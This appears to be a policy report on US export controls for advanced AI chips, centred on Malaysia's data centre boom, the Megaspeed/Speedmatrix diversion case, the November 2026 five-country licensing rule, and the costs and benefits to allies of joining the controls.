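Data centres have become one of Malaysia's largest sources of new investment. The government approved RM95.8 billion of data centre investment (about $24 billion at RM4 to the dollar) in the first half of 2026, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). That was 43.9% of all investment approved in the period, up from 0.4%, or RM1.25 billion, in the whole of 2021. These approvals are for planned spending, and only 55 or 56 of the country's 117 approved data centres were operating in late November 2026.

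People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, Teoh reports. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, the network and the cooling. If all the capacity serving China ran H100s, the number of chips would be:

0.7 gigawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = 500,000

The real number is probably much lower, because many data centres run websites, payment systems and other software that doesn't need AI chips. But the November 2026 rule's threshold for remote access is about 758 H100s per Chinese customer, which use only about one megawatt, so even a small part of the 700 megawatts serving China could include many customers above the limit.

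Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, according to Teoh. The cap limits the Chinese share of a partner's business but not the number of chips, so a partner that doubled in size could also double its Chinese business. The Malaysian government can't enforce the cap, because it's a condition of doing business with Nvidia.

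The cap is hard to reconcile with the estimate that half of the capacity serves China. American cloud companies also have data centres in Malaysia and probably have few Chinese customers there. If they held 30% of the capacity and everyone else stayed within the cap, Chinese customers would use at most:

0.7 × 49% ≈ 34%

Either the industry estimate is too high or much of the capacity falls outside Nvidia's cap. The second is plausible because some data centres provide only space, power and cooling, and their tenants bring their own servers.

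### How lenders and investors reacted

The industry suffered in November even before the new American rule took effect. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, though this was their impression and not a count of loans. They expected delays of up to six months while they waited for Washington to clarify its policy. A lender can't expect a data centre to repay its debt if the chips never arrive. One investment banker said no lender would finance a company once the United States had opened an investigation into it.

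YTL Power, whose parent company YTL is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost about an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, within a few days. Investors were trying to work out how much of its data centre business depended on Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that American prosecutors link to chip diversion. An analyst could say only what would follow if Megaspeed accounted for a meaningful part of YTL's capacity. The lack of public information about data centre customers was a problem for shareholders as well as customs officers. With better disclosure, investors might have learned that YTL had little exposure, or sold their shares earlier.

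### What officials said about Speedmatrix

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a data centre tenant that brings its own servers. It has an office in Johor, the state next to Singapore, where much of Malaysia's data centre industry is based. Malaysian officials changed their position on the company several times in November.

On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later he said the government had no plans to investigate. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report, he couldn't see which law the authorities would use if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres.

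Johari was probably right about the law. Importing the chips needed no permit, and letting a Chinese customer use them in Johor broke no obvious Malaysian rule. But his answer assumed the chips had stayed in Malaysia, which was the fact in dispute.

On the morning of 13 November, Johari said Malaysia would facilitate any formal request to investigate Speedmatrix, as The Star's *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari* (2026) reports. Within a few hours his ministry issued a correction, saying that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was working with customs to find out whether they had re-exported any of their chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry said these visits were routine monitoring and did not clear the company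 of wrongdoing.

That caution was justified. A visit can establish that some servers are present, but without import records it can't establish that none have gone.

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. The second point is surprising, because Singapore's police had spent more than a year trying to find out what happened to servers that companies had sent to Malaysia. The police may have made informal inquiries, but if not, they missed one of the most obvious sources of evidence.

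The ministry then widened its checks. On 19 November, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review under its own law whether companies had re-exported chips brought into or routed through the country (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). He added that data centres using advanced American chips must also comply with US regulations.

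By the end of the month Megaspeed was on a US trade blacklist, along with six related companies, including Speedmatrix and another Malaysian company, MSFusion. Johari advised data centres to avoid all seven. The News International describes his advice as an order not to host them or lease them capacity, but it is unclear which Malaysian law would let the ministry punish a data centre that ignored it. Evicting Speedmatrix could also make its servers harder to trace, because the company would have to move them out of buildings that officials have visited.

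### The law under consideration

On 12 November Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of powerful chips. Companies applying to build a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) they planned to bring in, AsiaOne reports. The government has not published a bill.

This would supply some of the numbers that inspectors lack. It would help more if the final law covers tenants, since an operator that only rents out space may not know which chips are inside a customer's locked cages. The law would also have to cover the data centres that Malaysia has already approved. Figures on an application form go out of date, so companies would need to report when they add, sell or move servers.

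Johari's stated aim was to ensure that companies import restricted chips for use in Malaysia and not for re-export. A company renting those chips to ByteDance would meet that aim, because the chips would stay in Johor, but it could still need an American licence. To help enforce the US rule on remote access, the law would have to make data centres or their tenants identify large customers and the companies that ultimately own those customers.

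### What the trade agreement says on export controls

Malaysia has signed a much broader promise to follow American export controls. Anwar and President Trump signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia "shall" use its domestic regulatory process to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and make sure its companies don't undermine them.

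The commitment on blacklisted companies is weaker. Malaysia "shall" cooperate, consistent with its own law, "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies on the American Entity List. In return, the United States "may" take that cooperation into account when applying its export controls, which gives Malaysia no right to easier access to chips.

The Malaysian government played down Article 5.2. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says that the article only provides for cooperation on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law, and that Malaysia keeps the power to decide. This is a generous reading, because the reference to domestic process lets Malaysia choose how to align its controls, but "shall" and "all" leave it little room to choose whether to align them. It's less clear whether "in force" means the American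 controls that existed when the two governments signed or whatever controls Washington has at any given time. On the second reading, the article would cover the November 2026 rule.

None of this currently binds Malaysia. The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments certify in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Johari said in February 2026 that Malaysia had signed but not ratified it, according to The Vibes' *Putrajaya adopts cautious stance after US court overturns Trump tariffs* (2026). The US Supreme Court had just ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs didn't authorise them. In March, Johari called the agreement "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

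Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*, a commentary on the agreement, argues that the ruling removed the agreement's legal foundation. The ruling did remove much of Malaysia's reason to ratify, because Malaysia had made its concessions to get a tariff of 19% instead of 24% or more, and the court struck down the tariff. But the ruling was about the president's power to impose tariffs, and neither government appears to have formally terminated the agreement.

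Both governments have since acted as if the trade agreement still partly stands. In July Johari said Malaysia would have two years after ratification to meet its commitments on forced labour (Malaysiakini, *Forced labour*, 2026). In November Trump still counted Malaysia among the countries that had signed major trade deals with him (Astro Awani, *Trump puji kerjasama Anwar, iktiraf perjanjian Malaysia-AS*, 2026). Later that month Johari contested new American tariffs, complaining that Malaysia had been promised 19% and arguing that it should keep the benefit of having signed early (Malaysiakini, *'You promised us 19pct'*, 2026). Talks to keep the total tariff at or below 19% will continue into the first quarter of 2027, according to Winarno's *Malaysia teruskan rundingan, pertahan tarif AS tidak lebih 19 peratus* (2026).

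Johari's argument could bring back Article 5.2, because if Malaysia wants the tariff it negotiated in 2025, American officials can ask for the export control commitments that came with it.

The agreement would also limit how Malaysia could close its own gap on imports. Article 2.1 bars Malaysia from import licensing that restricts American goods. But World Trade Organization rules, which the agreement uses for its definitions, allow "automatic" licensing, in which a government approves every application and mainly collects information. Malaysia could probably use such a system to register AI chips even if the agreement took effect.

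### Neutrality and dependence on American chips

Malaysia's policy is to stay neutral between the United States and China. On 1 December Anwar promised to enforce export laws but said his government would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. The 2025 permit fits this policy because it applies to American chips going anywhere and doesn't mention China. Malaysia can present it as a way to stop companies misusing its ports, without taking a position on whether China should have the chips.

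Screening data centre customers would be harder to present as neutral, because the American rule singles out companies with headquarters in China and a few other places. So far the government has mostly left screening to the companies. In 2025 it told them to comply with relevant international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions, and in November 2026 Sim told data centres to follow US rules. Johari's ministry also planned to notify all 117 approved projects of the American requirements once Washington officially communicated them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A Malaysian data centre may then turn away a Chinese customer to protect its supply of Nvidia chips, and the government can truthfully tell Beijing that it hasn't banned anyone.

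This arrangement depends on how badly the companies need American chips. For now they need them badly, because Chinese chipmakers have few AI chips to spare for export. The United States was also Malaysia's largest export market in 2024, buying RM198.65 billion of goods, including RM56.2 billion of semiconductors. China has leverage too, because its companies are important data centre customers. But operators that lose Chinese tenants can look for others, and they can't serve any AI company without chips. If the two governments force a choice, most operators will probably follow the American rules.

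Malaysia has no register of AI chips, probably because it wanted to make data centres easy to build and had little reason to count the chips until the United States started asking where they had gone. Neutrality doesn't explain the lack of a register, since one could treat American, Chinese and Malaysian owners alike and leave the government free to decide what to do with the information.

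## What happens to countries that Washington treats as diversion risks?

The United States doesn't need Malaysia's or Singapore's agreement to restrict the chips that go there, because its re-export rules already cover those chips. It can instead sort countries by how much it trusts them and require licences for shipments to the less trusted ones. Two rules have taken this approach since January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule covered the whole world, but the government never enforced it. The Trump administration's November 2026 rule singles out five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

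### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions that depended on the country and the buyer. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply.

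The exemptions divided countries into three groups, known as tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, where most local buyers could get chips without an individual licence. The bottom tier, which faced a near-ban, was China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All other countries were in the middle tier, with a limit on how many chips each could receive.

| Jurisdiction | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
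|---|---|---|
| UK, Canada, Australia | Top tier | Not on the five-country list |
| Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | Top tier | Not on the list |
| The other 17 EU countries | Middle tier | Not on the list |
| Singapore, Malaysia | Middle tier | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered buyers |

The limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027. In H100s, that is:

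790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000

The 50,000 H100s allowed under the limit would need about 70 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, which is a twentieth of Malaysia's data centre capacity in late 2026. But several kinds of purchase didn't count towards the limit. A single buyer could get about 1,700 H100s a year, and a company that met strict security standards could apply for permission to buy up to about 320,000 over two years.

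A government could also double its country's limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. This was the closest the United States has come to a standing offer of more chips in return for cooperation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also updated an existing authorisation for trusted data centres, rewarding companies as well as governments for better security.

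### Why almost nobody liked it

The rule would have split the EU's single market by limiting the supply of chips to Poland but not to France, even though servers move freely between them. The European Commission objected at once, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland had particular reason to feel insulted because it hosts thousands of American troops.

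Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft, which stood to benefit from its exemptions for large cloud companies, argued in February 2025 that customers in middle-tier countries would turn to China for AI infrastructure. That argument was weak in the short run, because Chinese chipmakers could barely supply their own market. Uncertainty was a better reason to object, because a data centre operates for decades and nobody in Portugal or Malaysia could know how many chips Washington would allow after 2027.

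But unlike a short list of suspect countries, the rule required a licence or an exemption everywhere, so a smuggler could not simply move an order from a restricted country to an unrestricted one. The top tier would still have been a weak point, though its exemption excluded buyers headquartered outside that tier.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS promised a replacement but did not fully specify what it would contain.

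The replacement took 18 months. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, to stop chips reaching China through those countries. Malaysia introduced its own export permit ten days later. It probably hoped to show that American licences were unnecessary. If so, the permit delayed them by 16 months at most.

### What the five-country rule requires

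Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips and related software and technology to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. This requirement is separate from the rule's control on remote access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the five countries' risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. A busy port will have a higher-than-normal risk however well its customs officers work, so it could never get off a list based on that standard. If the standard is unacceptable risk, a government could get off the list by reducing the risk to a level that Washington accepts.

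The list also doesn't closely match the known cases. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand have appeared in investigations, but Brazil's inclusion is surprising because the best-known routes run through Asia. Japan is not on the list, despite the alleged order for Megaspeed through a Japanese company. Washington may have weighed Japan's help with chipmaking equipment against that risk, or may have been reluctant to offend a close ally.

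The licence requirement does not apply when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the seller meets certain reporting requirements. The table shows how this works for chips above the control threshold, assuming no buyer or user is Chinese-owned.

| Transaction | Licence needed under the five-country rule? |
|---|---|
| A Taiwanese factory ships servers to a Malaysian cloud company in Johor | Yes |
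| The same factory ships them to Microsoft's data centre in Johor | No, if the seller reports the shipment as required |
| The Malaysian company sells its used servers to another Malaysian company | Yes |
| An Australian cloud company brings servers into Singapore | Yes |
| The same Australian company brings servers into Sydney | No |
| A Singaporean trading company orders servers for delivery to Manila | Apparently not, if they don't pass through a listed country |

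The last row matters because much of Singapore's part in the trade is invoicing. BIS calls the requirement "destination-based", meaning that it depends on where the chips go, so a diverter could keep its Singaporean trading company and change the delivery address.

The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. It could restrict imports from those countries, downgrade their status in the export control system, or put companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List. Import restrictions would be the most serious threat to Malaysia, which sells more to the United States than to any other country.

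Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect before public comment. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and can then revise it. Morrison Foerster reports a 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit when the rule took effect.

The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including several exemptions, but kept the one for manufacturing. It restored older licence requirements for countries in several American risk groups, such as Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The five countries therefore joined a much longer list of countries for which exporters need licences.

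### Nvidia's halt and the first reactions

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned after reports linked him to a former Megaspeed executive and returned within weeks. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the Commerce Department was trying to show it was cracking down after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The announcement also came as President Trump left to meet President Xi in China, and Reuters notes that Trump often threatens Beijing over technology before such meetings.

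If the timing was partly tactical, better customs checks may not be enough for the five governments, because they can't do much about pressure on an American cabinet secretary or the state of trade talks between Washington and Beijing.

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That is true of Blackwell chips, but the United States still considers applications to sell China the older H200. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers now has to apply for a licence too, though it can ask for better chips than the H200.

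A week after the rule took effect, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) says it was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. The report did not mention Brazil.

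The rule allows shipments to American-owned data centres to continue without a licence, so if Nvidia stopped those as well, it was probably being cautious. Wrongly shipping a server could bring a large penalty and more bad publicity. A delay costs Nvidia little when other customers are waiting for the same chips, and mostly hurts the buyer.

Buyers also had no guidance on how to apply for a licence, one cloud executive told the *Financial Times*, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The 90-day deadline for data centres with existing Chinese customers doesn't help a Malaysian company waiting for new servers, because the servers can't ship until it has a licence.

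Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), and then began talks with BIS about continued access. Malaysia's prime minister ordered a study of the rule's effects. On 9 December Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, chair of the country's investment authority, said he expected no short-term impact on existing companies but could not yet judge the long-term impact, as Malaysiakini's *US licensing rules for Nvidia chips unlikely to affect Malaysia* (2026) reports. Officials had given companies a week to comment.

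His short-term forecast is plausible for companies that already have their chips, and for Malaysia's many chip packaging plants, which may be able to use the manufacturing exemption. It is less plausible for data centres still waiting for servers, especially as lenders had begun to hold back before the rule took effect.

A licence requirement doesn't necessarily cause a long-term shortage. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both approvals followed months of talks between governments, and both buyers had strong political backing. A medium-sized cloud company in Johor would need a licensing process that doesn't depend on high-level diplomacy.

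### Does the exclusion favour American cloud companies?

It clearly does. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with local companies to rent out computing power in Southeast Asia, and only the local companies need a licence under the five-country rule. Even a quick approval takes time, and US policy allows up to 90 days before an undecided application goes to the president. Suppose a Malaysian company has ordered 1,000 B200s and could rent each for $3 an hour. If it waits 90 days for a licence, it loses:

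1,000 × $3 × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ $6.5 million

The company may also have to pay for an empty building in the meantime, and a customer who can't wait may sign a long contract with an American competitor. The wait could be longer than 90 days. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of export licence applications were stuck at the Commerce Department.

There is a reasonable security case for the exclusion. American investigators can demand records from Microsoft in an American court, and a company worth trillions of dollars has much more to lose than to gain from selling a few thousand servers to China. Exempting such companies also gives BIS fewer applications to review, leaving its staff more time for unfamiliar buyers. American companies remain subject to the remote-access control.

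But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude test of whether it can be trusted. A diverter could set up an American company and present it as the parent of a Malaysian buyer. BIS would look for real management, not just a postal address, but it would first have to notice the deception. Prosecutors have already accused smugglers of inventing more complicated cover stories.

The exclusion also treats allies worse than the AI Diffusion Rule did. Under that rule, a British or Australian cloud company could apply for the same worldwide permission as an American one. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The November rule exempts only companies with American headquarters, so a British company expanding in Singapore gets no exemption, even though the UK has its own controls on AI chips and is a member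 of Pax Silica.

BIS could remove much of the unfairness without giving up the security benefit by extending the exclusion to any company, wherever its headquarters, that opens its records to inspectors and reports where its chips are. If it keeps the exclusion for American companies alone, people in the region will find it easier to believe that the rule is partly about market share.

### Will the trade move to countries not on the list?

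Some restricted chips will probably be rerouted through third countries, as happened after the United States and its allies cut off chip sales to Russia in 2022. Exports to Russia's neighbours jumped. *The New York Times*, citing a BIS document, reported that Armenia imported about six times as many American chips and processors in 2022 as in the year before, and sent nearly all of them on to Russia.

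EU exports to Russia fell by far more than EU exports to the Caucasus and Central Asia rose, so diversion made up for only part of the lost trade. But total trade is a poor measure of how well controls work on small, valuable goods, because Russia could manage with fewer German cars and still buy enough chips for its missiles.

The evidence for AI chips is more mixed. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirements to more than 40 countries beyond the arms-embargoed group, partly to stop diversion through them. It left out Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, which later became the main worry. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around the same month. It looks like diversion shifted to the countries left out, but BIS had also just restricted the chips that Nvidia redesigned for China, which gave buyers there a new reason to smuggle. Malaysia's data centre industry was already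 growing quickly, helped by cheap land and Singapore's earlier pause on new data centres.

Renting is a clearer example. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies had been training more of their models in overseas data centres since April, when Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The companies could lawfully use better chips there, so the restriction did more to move their computing abroad than to prevent it.

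How much business moves this time will depend on what kind it is. A smuggler needs only a trading company, a bank account and a freight firm, and could set up in the Philippines or India within weeks. A data centre operator with a half-built site in Johor would lose its grid connection if it moved to Manila. New projects are easier to move, so Malaysia could lose legitimate investment to its neighbours while smugglers keep operating from other countries.

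Washington can respond to a new diversion route by adding countries to its list, but it will always act late. In the Super Micro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks. Before listing a country, BIS would need to spot the new route, confirm that it carries diverted chips and consult other departments. By then, smugglers could have moved several shipments of that size. Each addition would also put more honest buyers through the licence process. If BIS kept adding countries, it would end up with something close to the worldwide requirement that it abandoned in 2025.

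Taiwan publishes its exports by product and destination, so a sudden rise in chip shipments to an unlisted country could give an early warning of diversion. The rise would not prove smuggling, since legitimate projects may be moving there too, but comparing the shipments with the country's spare data centre power would help tell the two apart. A country with 50 megawatts of unused data centre capacity can run about 36,000 more H100s. If 60,000 arrived, the other 24,000 would either be in storage, losing value every month, or have gone elsewhere.

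## What does a government lose and gain by joining?

American law already covers advanced AI chips wherever they go, so a government that joins the controls adds its own laws, customs officers and police to help enforce them. Joining would hurt the country mainly through Chinese retaliation and lost business with China. The benefits would have to come mostly from the United States, which has made few firm promises.

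A simple way to combine lost sales with the risk of retaliation is:

expected cost = lost sales + (chance of retaliation × damage if it happens)

Suppose a government expects joining to cost its country $50 million in sales and sees a one-in-ten chance of retaliation costing $2 billion. The expected cost is $50 million + (0.1 × $2 billion), or $250 million, and four-fifths of that comes from retaliation that probably won't happen. The figures are invented, but they show why joining can be a hard decision even for a country with little chip trade.

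### How China has retaliated before

Canada's experience is the closest precedent for helping to enforce American law. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, because the United States wanted to try her for fraud connected with American sanctions on Iran. Within days China detained two Canadians and held them for more than 1,000 days. In March 2019 China also stopped two large Canadian companies from selling it canola, an oilseed. The Canadian canola industry estimated that it had lost between C$1.5 billion and C$2.4 billion by August 2020.

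Australia lost less from China's trade restrictions than the fall in its sales to China suggests. In 2020, after the Australian government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and several other products. Sales of the targeted goods to China fell by A$5.4 billion over the year to mid-2021, according to the Australian treasurer, but sales of the same goods to other countries rose by A$4.4 billion. Coal and barley producers found new buyers, but winemakers couldn't replace their sales to mainland China, which almost disappeared. China didn't restrict iron ore, probably because it couldn't have replaced Australian supplies.

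Since 2023 China has relied more on its own export controls. It produces about 98% of the world's primary gallium and more than half of its refined germanium, two metals that go into chips and optical equipment. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its controls on lithography machines, China announced that exporters of either metal would need a licence. China exported neither metal that August, according to customs data. In December 2024 China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

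The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete halt in Chinese gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, roughly 0.01% of its annual output. Though small for the country, the loss would be serious for a company that can't make its product without gallium. China also has trouble with diversion. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had soared since China's ban.

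Controls on rare earths did more damage. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them, in response to American tariffs. The requirement applied to every country, and China's magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier. Some European car parts makers stopped production lines, although Europe had no part in the dispute. Exports had recovered by August, after Washington and Beijing reached a deal. As part of the easing of tensions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped a licence requirement for chip design software that it had imposed weeks earlier.

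An ally could draw two conclusions from 2025. Staying out of American controls doesn't guarantee protection from Chinese retaliation, as European manufacturers found. And when retaliation hurts enough, Washington may trade away a control that it has just asked its allies to copy.

### China's rules against foreign sanctions

Chinese law can also punish companies for obeying foreign controls. Rules issued in January 2021 let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers unjustified, and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets Chinese companies sue firms that carry out discriminatory measures against them. The regulations of April 2026 added to these powers. A British bank with branches in Shanghai could therefore be sued there for refusing a payment that British law forbids.

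China also keeps an "unreliable entity list", its counterpart to the American Entity List. In October 2025 it added TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, including Huawei's, to find out how they work. The listing barred Chinese organisations from doing business with the company or giving it information. China can use the list to punish one company without starting a trade dispute with a country.

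China's response to the November 2026 rule has so far been mostly verbal. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

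A week later China instead extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users remains in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) linked the new date to the US-China trade truce, which is due for renewal by 10 January.

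Beijing has a reason to hold off retaliating against Washington. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials blame divisions within the US administration for the new controls and see their relationship with Trump as the best way to stop more. Allies have no such relationship to protect them, and because the truce is between Washington and Beijing, China could keep it while retaliating against Canada or Malaysia.

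### Lost sales and replacement suppliers

Export controls can cost suppliers more than the sales they forbid. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls lost about $130 billion in market value, or $857 million each on average. The companies didn't find enough new customers elsewhere to replace the Chinese ones.

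How much the six risk losing depends on what the controls cover. ASML could lose billions of euros if the controls covered servicing and older lithography machines. Malaysian data centres could lose Chinese tenants, while a British or Canadian server dealer with no Chinese customers would lose nothing.

In the longer term, buyers may permanently replace Western products with Chinese ones. The Congressional Research Service reports the argument that controls encourage China to develop its own technology, but points out that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance and shut out foreign companies as local ones caught up. Controls probably speed up a change that Beijing already wanted.

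That change is well advanced inside China but has hardly begun elsewhere. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could break American export controls, because it believed Huawei had developed them in violation of those controls. The following week a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using 3,000 Ascend chips, and her ministry withdrew the statement a day later. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

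A country that restricts AI chip exports today is unlikely to lose its customers to a Chinese supplier immediately. A country that restricts chipmaking equipment is more likely to lose them permanently, because a factory in China that has spent two years adapting its production to a Chinese machine has little reason to switch back.

### What can Washington offer in return?

Most of the six already have the clearest reward so far, an exemption from American controls on foreign-made chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to these machines in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A machine could fall under the rule because it contained a chip made with American technology, as almost every modern machine does. BIS exempted exports from the UK, Canada, Australia and nearly all EU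 countries, but not from Singapore or Malaysia.

The exemption is worth most to the Netherlands and Germany, which make chipmaking machines or important parts for them, and much less to Canada or Australia. It does not cover AI chips, which come under a separate foreign direct product rule with no such exemption.

Singapore and Malaysia were left out partly because American toolmakers manufacture there. Applied Materials builds machines in Singapore and Lam Research in Penang, so an exemption could have let American companies supply Chinese factories from Southeast Asia. Washington would probably want both governments to control those exports themselves before it gave up its own licence requirement.

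Relief from the November 2026 rule would benefit Singapore and Malaysia more than an equipment exemption would. The UK, Canada and Australia, which the rule doesn't list, could ask for their cloud companies to get the same exclusion that American ones get in Southeast Asia.

Congress may add incentives of its own. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says his AI Overwatch Act "supercharges exports of American AI to allies and partners" (House Foreign Affairs Committee). But a law that makes exporting easier for American companies doesn't give a foreign government a right to the chips.

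### What has the United States sold to China since January 2026?

The case-by-case review introduced in January 2026 is limited to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions. The seller must certify that exports to China won't delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples. There is also a cap on volume:

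shipments to China and Macau ≤ 50% of shipments to customers in the United States

If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Chinese buyers could therefore get up to a third of the two countries' combined supply. The cap applies to each product separately and rises with American sales.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States. A distributor in Singapore that wants to re-export an H200 to China still faces a presumption of denial, and so does a Chinese company that wants one for its subsidiary in Johor. Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than for the same chips in Malaysia, where a local data centre might have earned rent by hosting them.

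Sales began slowly. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). They then grew. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $27,000 a chip, that is:

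$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

Washington had approved ten buyers, so this fits Reuters' report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. It fits less well with another Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was limiting imports. Those chips would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not have counted them as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

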